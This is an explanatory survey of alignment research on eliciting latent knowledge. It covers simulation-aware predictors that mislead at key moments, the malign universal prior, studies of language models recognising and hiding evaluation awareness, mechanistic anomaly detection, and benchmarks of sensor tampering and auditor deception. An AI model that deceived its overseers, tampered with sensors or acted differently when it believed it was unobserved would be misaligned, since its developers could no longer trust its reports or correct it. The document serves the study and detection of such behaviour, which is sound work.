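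Whoever runs a simulation controls everything a predictor inside it observes, so to forecast accurately, the predictor has to account for what they will choose to show it.

### Expecting interference at key moments

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes an AI that honestly predicts the world but thinks it may be in a simulation. It decides that the most likely kind of simulation is one created to influence predictors like it. It makes reasonable forecasts in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it concludes that the simulators are fairly likely to introduce errors, because this is when they would "cash in" their influence.

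From the outside, this looks like a treacherous turn, although the AI is still trying to predict accurately. *Core assumptions of ELK* describes the usual assumption that the predictor only makes predictions and does not try to mislead anyone. Christiano's predictor satisfies that assumption but still misleads people. He considers most failures of this type even more speculative than deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because doing so serves a hidden goal.

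For the vault, suppose the predictor thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in a simulation. It also thinks the simulators want the owners of real vaults to leave their doors open, so they will tend to show an empty pedestal after any plan that bolts them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Chance of a diamond on screen if the vault is real | Chance if it is simulated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
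| Bolt the doors | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Leave the doors open | 20% | 95% | 65% |

Each forecast is 0.4 times the real chance plus 0.6 times the simulated one. The planner leaves the doors open, and because the vault is real, the owner loses the diamond four times in five. The ranking of the planner's options changes once the predictor's probability of being in a simulation passes about 53%. The owner couldn't detect the problem from the predictor's record, because the predictor expects the simulators to imitate reality on ordinary days.

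In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines people asking an honest oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with neighbouring aliens or of giving in to their demands for territory. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that short simulations containing only an oracle and its observations take very little compute, so there could be millions of them for every real decision. It also concludes that the values common among civilisations able to run such simulations are closer to the aliens' values than to ours. It therefore forecasts that the president will approve if people give in, because it expects the simulators to show it that outcome.

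In this scenario, the simulators influence the real world only because a real oracle expects to be in one of their simulations.

### The universal prior

The argument has an older and more technical form. As *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts, Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is an idealised method for predicting any sequence of data. It considers every possible program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It keeps the programs whose output matches the data so far, and predicts roughly as follows:

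P(next bit is 1 | data) = weight of programs that output the data and then 1 / weight of programs that output the data and then any bit.

The worry is that many of the matching programs may contain agents who are deliberately imitating the data. The argument needs seven premises.

1. A short program can generate a whole universe. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points to the Game of Life, whose simple rules can produce very rich outcomes.
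2. Agents with preferences appear in some of these universes and gain control of a lot of resources.
3. Some of them want to affect other universes, and realise that people elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They can work out where a program would be likely to read data out of their universe, and control what it finds there.
5. They use this channel to reproduce the observations of some decision-maker, so the program that generates their universe matches that person's data.
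6. Together, programs like theirs have at least as much weight as the programs that describe the decision-maker's real surroundings.
7. At an important moment they continue the data in a way that serves their own goals, which changes the forecast.

The sixth premise is the most surprising, since a program with a civilisation of manipulators in it sounds more complicated than one without. But to output the vault's footage, a program without manipulators has to locate one camera, on one planet, at one time, as well as generate our universe. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) more or less reduces the question to whether describing the manipulators' laws of physics takes more bits than pointing to our predictor. The program with manipulators needs no bits for much of that pointer, because the manipulators only care about imitating the observations of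 decision-makers and ignore dust clouds and the insides of stars.

Suppose finding the camera takes 200 bits, while the manipulators' program needs 120 bits for their universe and 60 to specify whose observations they are imitating. Their program is 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times the weight. More footage doesn't reduce this advantage as long as they keep imitating the camera correctly.

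Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai, in which one universe runs a trillion simulations of a planet in another universe with the same physics. Dai argues that each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, so together they far outweigh it. But specifying one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of their number. The simulations outweigh the real planet only if locating the planet takes more bits than locating the whole collection of simulations. That could be true if the planet's universe contains a vast number of planets and the simulating civilisation has filled much of its own universe with computers.

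### Whether the manipulators could succeed

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the fourth premise. The rules by which a program writes its output don't affect the universe inside it, so the inhabitants have no evidence about what those rules are. In the post's example, there are 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants choose between them because all are equally likely.

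Christiano replied that the inhabitants could ignore the rules they cannot influence and target many of the others at once. They might write their message in clumps of matter the size of stars, or in the highest-energy events in their universe. He thinks a simple rule is more likely to read data from places like these than from a camera on Earth, which is also an arbitrary place to look. Even if a civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying this, the weight of the programs in which it does so falls by only about 7 bits. The two did not reach agreement.

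*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but any practical approximation has to favour programs that finish quickly, and a program that must first evolve a civilisation, which then simulates other universes, is extremely slow.

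One reader answered that an expert advising a government can learn how to win its trust without copying it. Another described a type of manipulative program that a rough approximation lacks the compute to run to the end, so the program would affect the forecast only if the approximation had far more compute. If so, the danger grows as the approximation improves, and it may be absent from any approximation people could build.

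Wyeth adds that the manipulators' universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, and contain a lot of computing power and inhabitants who care very much about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although this evidence accumulates slowly. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. But he now thinks a predictor using it would give the possibility more weight than we should, because the prior assigns a low probability to the predictor running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. The prior therefore also assigns a low probability to the predictor's data coming from a sensor on a robot, and a universe full of agents who imitate such data would help explain why the predictor receives them.

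These objections matter less for Matolcsi's version, which doesn't need the universal prior or require simulators to find an output channel in an unknown program. It only requires a capable predictor to believe that simulations of its situation outnumber real instances. This version could apply to a trained network, which doesn't search through all programs but might learn to reason about simulations. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will have practical importance in the near future, and thinks there are more ordinary reasons not to trust an oracle's forecasts.

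### Which vault the question is about

Suppose the predictor is sure that the diamond is safe, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in a simulation. The owner asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?" If "the vault" means whatever is producing the predictor's observations, the honest answer is "yes", because it contains a diamond, real or simulated. If it means a physical building, the honest answer is "no", because the predictor thinks there is only a 40% chance that such a vault exists with a diamond inside. Both answers meet the definition used by Friedl and colleagues, since each is the most probable one under the predictor's model. The question has two meanings because that model includes a possibility the owner didn't have in mind.

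She can choose a meaning by rewording the question. Here are the answers for the two plans above, assuming the camera shows what is on the pedestal in both the real and the simulated vault.

| Question | Bolt the doors | Leave the doors open |
|---|---|---|
| Will the diamond be in the vault you are observing, real or simulated? | 55%, "yes" | 65%, "yes" |
| Will a physical diamond be in a physical vault? | 37%, "no" | 8%, "no" |
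| If the vault is physical, will the diamond be in it? | 92%, "yes" | 20%, "no" |

Only the last wording gives the owner a "yes" for the good plan and a "no" for the bad one. She is asking about a physical vault, so the predictor's estimate of what simulators would do doesn't help her.

Training a reporter to give that answer is harder than stating the question. If people label ordinary cases in which the diamond is safe, their labels rule out the reading that requires a physical vault to exist, because the answer under that reading is always "no". The labels don't distinguish the other two readings, which give the same answer whenever the predictor expects simulators to imitate reality. A reporter trained on these labels could therefore answer about "the vault you are observing" and fail only when the predictor expects interference.

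The predictor must also have computed what would happen in a physical vault. If it assigns a 99.99% probability to being in a simulation, the physical case makes up a ten-thousandth of its forecast, so training barely rewards modeling that case carefully. This is a milder form of the problem with matrix plans.

Matolcsi argues that the owner and the predictor can have good reasons to disagree, so she need not adopt its 60% herself. In his story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if he existed, but it has only ever received one sentence from him. The farmer's experience is evidence only for him, so he would be right to reject the oracle's belief even if a reporter translated it perfectly.

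Matolcsi thinks asking for probabilities was the bigger mistake. A decision about a real vault or a real war usually matters far more than the same decision in a short simulation, so people should weight each possibility by what is at stake. If the real case matters a million times as much, a 60% chance of being in a simulation accounts for less than two millionths of the total weight. The owner would then choose almost exactly as if she had asked about a physical vault.

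### Whether models recognise tests

Current language models provide evidence about a related belief, that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, and examining its internal activations.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five closed questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each commercial family.

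Some of this apparent skill may come from the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every group of judges found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The researchers corrected for part of this effect. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about tests while doing other work.

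Written reasoning gives more direct evidence of that, but misses a lot. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over training. For later models, the rate can fall while the ability rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

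| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in an evaluation without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. But the question itself may have prompted the idea, so the higher figure doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was thinking about a test during the task.

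A probe can look for signs in a model's activations that it suspects a test, without asking the model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such probes with what models write. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested six open models on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

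Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model, and another model acting as judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction in the activations could achieve. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations of Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models towards the "evaluator" side, those three models mentioned tests more often.

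Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in style and subject, so a probe can separate them even if the models have drawn no conclusion about why they received a prompt. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that these models know about the test and keep quiet. By the standards of Herrmann and Levinstein, the effect of pushing the activations is some evidence that the models use what the probe detects, but the weak correlation on individual prompts counts against calling the probe's reading a belief.

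### A model trained to mark its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label for each prompt. They trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations and the sign in its reasoning but to keep using the sign in its answers. The table shows how often it used the sign when a system prompt identified it as a member of this family.

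| Prompts | No statement about the setting | Told that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The sign mostly follows what the model has learned about its situation. It is an imperfect label, because the model almost never used it in the agentic scenarios, even after being told outright that they were an evaluation.

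Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that converts activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. They built them all on the original model so that none could learn what the sign meant. None reliably predicted the sign, although the model relied on conspicuous cues such as the format of an exam question. Either the methods miss a real belief, or the sign and the methods track different things.

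Changing a model's awareness of tests can change its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite September 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluations changed how often models took covert actions. Other work they cite found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

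### From tests to simulations

Like Christiano's predictor, a model that recognises a test has a belief about where its inputs come from, may act on that belief only in certain situations, and doesn't have to mention it. The experiments suggest that developers shouldn't expect to find such a belief by reading the model's reasoning or attaching a simple probe.

A model that recognises a test is usually right, and has picked up on something in the prompt, such as a multiple-choice format. The predictor in the vault, by contrast, would be wrong. It would have reached its conclusion from a general argument about how many simulations exist, not from anything in the footage, so more realistic footage would not change its mind. A tested model may also change what it does because it thinks someone is watching or that its actions have no real consequences. Christiano's predictor changes only its forecast,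 because it expects someone to alter what it sees next, an expectation that none of these experiments tested for.

Researchers can at least check a model's beliefs about whether it is being tested, because they know which transcripts came from a test. To train a probe for the belief "this whole world is a simulation", a developer could tell a model that it is in one, much as Heidari and colleagues told their models that they were talking to an evaluator. But the probe might detect only that the model had read such a statement, and miss a predictor that had reached the conclusion by itself.

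## Checking whether an observation has its normal cause

Suppose a predictor has forecast a diamond on the screen in thousands of cases where the diamond really was there. Developers could study how it computes that forecast, then check whether it computes a new forecast in the same way. A replica, a false feed and a simulated world would all change the usual computation. Developers would not have to think of these cases in advance, and might not need a separate probe for each.

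This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), interviewing Mark Xu of ARC, presented it as a possible way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what that behaviour looks like. It grew out of the idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. During 2022, ARC shifted almost all of its work to this idea. ARC would examine why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, instead of translating the predictor's beliefs about the diamond.

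### The usual reason

A convincing picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to take the right values, views from different cameras have to be consistent, and the diamond has to look the same from one minute to the next. ARC wants an explanation that takes the predictor's trained weights as given and shows how they produce this pattern, rather than one that says developers trained the predictor to match reality and real diamonds look like this. In a simple predictor, the explanation might be that the network has a variable for each object and models their properties as stable. In a more complex one, it might involve light reflecting off stable arrangements of atoms.

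To define the test, let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as 1 if the model forecasts a diamond on the screen and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be a trusted dataset and E[f] the average of f over D. Given a new input x*, the test asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. If they account for little of it, the input is a mechanistic anomaly.

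A plan unlike anything in D can work by the usual mechanism, and an ordinary-looking plan can trigger a different one. For this reason, awestover's *MAD Agenda* also separates the problem from detecting inputs outside the training distribution.

### One glider or two

A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. In empty space it reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. ARC imagines a 100-by-100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), each of which reports whether its cell is alive. An agent can send in gliders from the edges, and a model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting grid and the agent's actions.

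In some training cases, the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, always because one glider has travelled the 50 diagonal cells between them at four steps per cell. But on a new input, one glider might pass the first sensor and crash into debris, while another arrives from a different edge and reaches the second sensor exactly 200 steps after the first reading. The two sensors would then give the same readings as in training.

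Let f be 1 if the model predicts this pair of readings and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that f averages 0.2 over the training set (an invented figure). Both new cases have f = 1, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to explain. The usual explanation is that a glider leaves the first sensor and nothing gets in its way. This explains the whole 0.8 when one glider crosses, and none of it when the first glider crashes. The two cases look different inside a model that simulates the grid, because 100 steps after the first reading, a crossing glider should be near (50, 50).

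Anyone who knows what a glider looks like could make that check by eye. ARC wants a procedure that does it automatically for networks whose variables nobody can interpret. With such a procedure, a planner could favour actions that clear away the debris and send one glider across. ARC sees little reason why simulating a human observer would be easier in this toy problem than translating the model's state, so training a classifier on labelled examples would probably also work here. The harder exercise is to tell the cases apart without labels for the coincidences.

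### Swapped diamonds, simulators and lazy predictors

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change. Normally this is because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but that explanation fails here because the arrangement changed. It also fails if the robber tampers with the camera, since the camera no longer records that light.

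ARC argues that the normal explanation for the diamond appearing on screen fails even if a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to break it. The swap is an enormous disturbance that someone designed to leave the structure looking the same. If a robber did something that kept the diamond on screen for the normal reason, ARC thinks we could plausibly define that as not stealing it.

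A predictor that suspects it is in a simulation should also fail the test at key moments, when its forecasts start to depend on what it thinks the simulators want. ARC expects the same of a model that secretly wants paperclips. During training, such a model predicts videos accurately to survive, and after deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may produce both behaviours, but for different reasons. Developers who caught the change could shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless even a brief shutdown would be disastrous or nobody could label the case correctly.

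Matolcsi, a former researcher at ARC who reviewed the obstacles to its plans in 2025, doubts that normal and abnormal causes can be separated so clearly. A scheming model that turns on its developers could be acting for its usual reason, which is that the action helps it gain power. The same problem arises in the simulation case. If the predictor always forecasts what the simulators will choose to show, and they normally choose to imitate reality, then a broad enough explanation also covers the key moment.

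ARC's examples don't include a lazy predictor, but we can extend the reasoning to one. Once the predictor has recognised a matrix plan and reused its diamond variable for the feed, the rest of its computation may look entirely normal. Only the step from the plan to a value for that variable differs. An explanation that began with the diamond variable would still apply, so the test would miss the tampering. The explanation has to begin with the plan for the test to detect it.

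### Leaving out the rare reasons

A real network may forecast a safe diamond for many reasons, and tampering may be one of them even if it never happened in training. Developers don't know which parts of the explanation describe tampering, but they may be confident that it accounts for less than some small fraction ε of the forecasts on trusted data.

ARC proposes a cautious rule based on that confidence. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect in training. On a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the least. If it fails to explain the forecast, treat the forecast as suspicious. Here is an example with invented numbers and ε = 0.1%:

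| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of the effect in training | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Result on a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | Accept |
| Bolted doors stop the thief | 4.94% | No | Accept |
| The vault drops a net on the thief | 0.05% | Yes | Reject |
| Something tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | Yes | Reject |

The rule rejects the net because the developers can't rule out that something this rare is tampering. Lowering ε to 0.03% would fix this, because any plausibly good set would then have to include the net but could still omit tampering. False alarms are harder to avoid when the diamond stays on screen for many different reasons, each of them rare. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms and ε is one in a billion, the rule could reject any of them. ARC considers these false alarms manageable, either with a smaller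 ε or by having the AI propose plans whose reasons for success are about as varied as those in training.

The rule also restricts what can count as a reason. Choosing reasons has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If a set of reasons could include any combination of cases, some set would include every training case but not the new one, and the rule would reject everything.

### A clever defence can look like tampering

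A smaller ε doesn't help with a defence that never occurred in training. If nobody tried to rob the vault in any trusted case, and the vault later stops a robber in some ingenious way, the diamond is on screen for a new reason, so the test may treat the defence like a false feed. ARC regards this as a much more severe problem than the false alarms about rare mechanisms. Developers could still accept superhuman plans that keep the diamond on screen by a familiar mechanism, but the vault couldn't use new kinds of defence.

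With only one sensor, the problem looks unfixable, because nothing shows where "the diamond is safe" belongs in the causal chain from the robber to the picture. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might show this. If nobody comes, or if the vault stops the robber, the diamond is safe, and that one fact explains both the picture and the weight on the plate. Tampering has to produce both readings without the diamond being safe.

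The revised test considers explanations that account for nearly all the agreement between the sensors in training and for each sensor's reading on the new input. It picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. If the plan is an ingenious defence, any such explanation has to include how the defence keeps the diamond safe. The usual links from a safe diamond to both sensors then explain why they agree, so the test accepts the plan. If the plan tampers with the sensors, an explanation can cover each reading separately without explaining the agreement, so the test rejects the plan. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but postponed most of the work until it understood explanations better.

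This repair would probably fail to detect lazy predictors, because the reused diamond variable produces both the picture and the reading on the plate. Their agreement then has its usual source within the network, although the real diamond may be gone. The repair ignores how the diamond variable got its value, which is the only step where a lazy predictor does anything unusual.

### What the method needs

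Developers first need a formal definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights produce stable diamonds. ARC is looking for heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do and can be revised when someone points out an omission. These arguments usually start from the presumption that two quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

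In the glider example, suppose each sensor shows a live cell on 1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the 200-step pattern would start on 0.01% of steps. The model predicts it on 0.2% of steps, 20 times as often. An argument that gliders cross unobstructed on about 0.19% of steps explains the difference, and the test can then check for this mechanism in new cases. ARC also thought that causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, might provide a suitable notion of explanation.

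Developers must then find the explanations automatically, because the networks are far too large to analyse by hand. ARC thought there was a good chance that no method could do this. It was still optimistic, partly because every other approach to ELK also seemed to fail on the hardest examples it knew. In those examples, gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator even from correct labels.

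Lastly, the trusted dataset has to be almost free of tampering. It doesn't need labelled examples of tricks that fool people, which is an advantage over training a reporter. It can also contain a few undetected fakes. Ten in a million could make training favour the human simulator, but that is far below an ε of 0.1%. If thieves had fooled the owner in 0.2% of the cases, though, the test would have to count their trick as a normal reason for a diamond to appear.

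### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

All of this assumes that an efficient test can tell two different mechanisms apart. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to explain how this assumption could fail. The test raises a random number a, smaller than n, to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

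Every prime n passes the Fermat test, which checks whether n divides a^n − a for a chosen integer a. Rare composites called Carmichael numbers also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A pass can therefore have two different causes, and the calculation doesn't show which one produced it.

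Suppose you use the test to search for a large prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among composites. The search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for plans predicted to produce a normal picture may find one that involves tampering, if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond and nothing in the predictor distinguishes the two.

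There are better primality tests than the Fermat test, and in every case Christiano knew of, a known efficient test could separate two clearly distinct mechanisms. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they found the better ones, and he saw no obvious way to derive those from it automatically. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

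If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection. Gradient descent can't train a reporter to recognise tampering, however strongly the loss rewards honesty, and interpretability would have the same limit. The owner would lose the diamond, but ARC's guarantee might not cover the case, because it would be odd to say that the predictor knew about the tampering.

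Developers would then need to use some other property of tampering. ARC suggests making the sensors so robust that nobody can fool them by accident, then looking for signs that the planner is trying to fool them. This might work even if the predictor can't distinguish the mechanisms, although a planner might also find successful plans without distinguishing them. Developers could instead make tampering harder than the intended task, but this brings back the earlier worry about having to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

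### Doubts about false alarms

Matolcsi, who worked on these problems at ARC until January 2025, expects false alarms to be common. For example, a robber might send a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault might build its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any test would count this as the usual reason and still reject a false feed. He worries that even a slightly different drill could set off the alarm, whereas his colleagues expected that only stranger events would. Neither side could check because there was no working algorithm.

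ARC's later answer, as he describes it, relies on half-finished tampering producing inconsistent observations. If you delete half the steps of an honest defence, the thief may get the diamond, but every camera will show the same empty pedestal. If you delete half the steps of a plan to tamper, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. This approach resembles the earlier proposal to compare covert tampering with visible tampering. It has difficulty with a plan to hire somebody else to tamper, because deleting a step may mean that nobody gets hired. It can also reject good plans. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the vault is defending them, deleting half the defence leaves the cameras showing different things.

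His biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the weights contain no further explanation. But a method for finding explanations can't accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as another brute fact, since a hidden motive could be behind it. The method needs some way to tell the two cases apart. It also needs a rule for when to stop explaining, or it could use its whole budget deriving laws of physics that the model never learned.

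Explanations that refer to goals pose a similar difficulty. "A competent AI wants the screen to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the feed. This is the child AI problem again, and Matolcsi never saw where ARC would draw the line. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

### Tests on trained networks

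Researchers can make progress on the detection problem without a superhuman predictor. ARC thinks existing models pose hard problems in anomaly detection, even though they don't pose hard cases of ELK. Its cleanest proposal is to create a backdoor by training a model to do a normal task on one dataset and to output large numbers on a second, secret one. A detector receives the model, the normal data and a new input, and has to recognise when the output is large because of the backdoor. This task is easy to score, and it gets harder if the detector's designers have to commit to their method before an attacker chooses the backdoor.

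Backdoors are artificial, so ARC also suggests testing detectors on behaviours that ordinary language models can produce in more than one way. A character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the model thinks the character doesn't know it. A model may agree that at least one of two statements is true because it believes the first or because it believes the second. A good detector would learn from many examples with one cause and notice when the behaviour had the other cause. The measurement-tampering benchmark by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues resembles the vault example more closely than these cases do.

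### From anomalies to estimates

In 2025, ARC adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running the network on random inputs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, since a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. An estimate based on the network's weights might reveal the risk without finding an example of failure.

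Michael Winer sets out the resulting plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Developers would watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use that record to estimate how often the network will cause a catastrophe. They would then train the network to lower the estimate. For a simple type of network with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, by computing statistics of the inputs and propagating them layer by layer. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks.

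Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. Winer reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. Nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, and he writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but work on it is mostly on hold while they try to explain why models perform well.

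In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano announced that he was returning as executive director. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In the discussion of the announcement, he acknowledged that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

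Better estimates alone would not solve the problem of deceptive observations. Christiano expects that an estimator could give the probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident, and that this probability would jump when a model tried to take over. The vault's owner could ask how likely an inspector would be to find an empty pedestal, but a plan that also fooled the inspector would keep the estimate low. Christiano suggests asking about an investigation after people shut down every AI, which he thinks would be a huge improvement but "still far from bulletproof". He writes that researchers will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of patterns in their observations, which was the original aim of anomaly detection.

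## Experiments with reporters on trained models

ARC has no working algorithm for explaining why sensors agree, but other researchers have trained reporters on existing networks and measured how often the reporters find a hidden fact. A high score means less if a human simulator would score as well. Researchers must also know the hidden fact to score the answers, so most have tested facts they planted themselves, and almost nobody has tested reporters on a wholly simulated feed.

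### A diamond in a Python program

The experiment closest to the SmartVault comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. The paper's simplest dataset consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing an object called Diamond, then runs some code for a protector and some for a robber. Three sensors measure the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the vault when the code finishes. A robber can fool the hardness sensor by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond, and other code rewrites the description so that it always contains "Diamond".

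Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy kinds of action, which never make a missing diamond look present, and 76 hard ones, which sometimes do. They built 5,000 trusted programs from easy actions alone and 20,000 untrusted ones from both kinds. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the diamond was safe and every sensor reported it present. In another 10%, every sensor reported it present although it was gone. The detectors learned from the code and the sensor readings, without labels showing which reports were false.

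The score is an AUROC, here the chance that a detector rates a random program with a real diamond as safer than a random program with a false report of one. A reporter that only predicted the sensor readings should score about 0.5, because the readings are the same in both groups. The test would therefore rule out a reporter that simulates someone who trusts the sensors, but not one that simulates a programmer who reads the code and spots the trick.

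The researchers first trained a small code model to predict the readings, which it did well (an AUROC of 0.97 for individual sensors). They then tried several ways to turn this predictor into a detector, including these four:

| Method | Why it might work |
|---|---|
| Train a probe to distinguish untrusted programs whose sensors disagree from trusted programs | Successful tampering may resemble tampering that fooled only some sensors |
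| Train a probe to distinguish trusted programs that report a diamond from untrusted ones that do | False reports may look less like the trusted cases than real ones do |
| Erase the direction in the activations that represents "every sensor reports a diamond", then train a probe on trusted programs | The probe can no longer just read off the predicted sensor readings |
| Leave some untrusted programs out when training the prediction that every sensor will report a diamond | The model has less reason to base that prediction on tampering |

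On the diamond programs, all four beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted set. It is unclear how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers, because the paper's results section and discussion are inconsistent on this.

The methods did less well on the other three datasets. In one, an AI in a story either earns a target profit or deceives the auditors, for example by forging the bank's website. The first three methods beat the baselines on this dataset, and looking for partial tampering worked best. But probes trained only on trusted stories, which people can judge, did worse than guessing on the rest. They scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. The first two methods also beat the baselines on a dataset of rewritten texts, but none did on a dataset of functions that passed their tests and could still be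 wrong. Roger and colleagues note that neither of these two datasets contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence.

One of the hard actions replaces the whole vault with a fake that has the properties of a vault with a diamond in it. Every sensor then reads the fake, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to a fully simulated feed. The main scores combine results on this trick with results on all the others. The researchers also invented every trick themselves, rather than having an AI search for plans that would get past the detectors. In the stories, even the "true" answer was GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be in the account.

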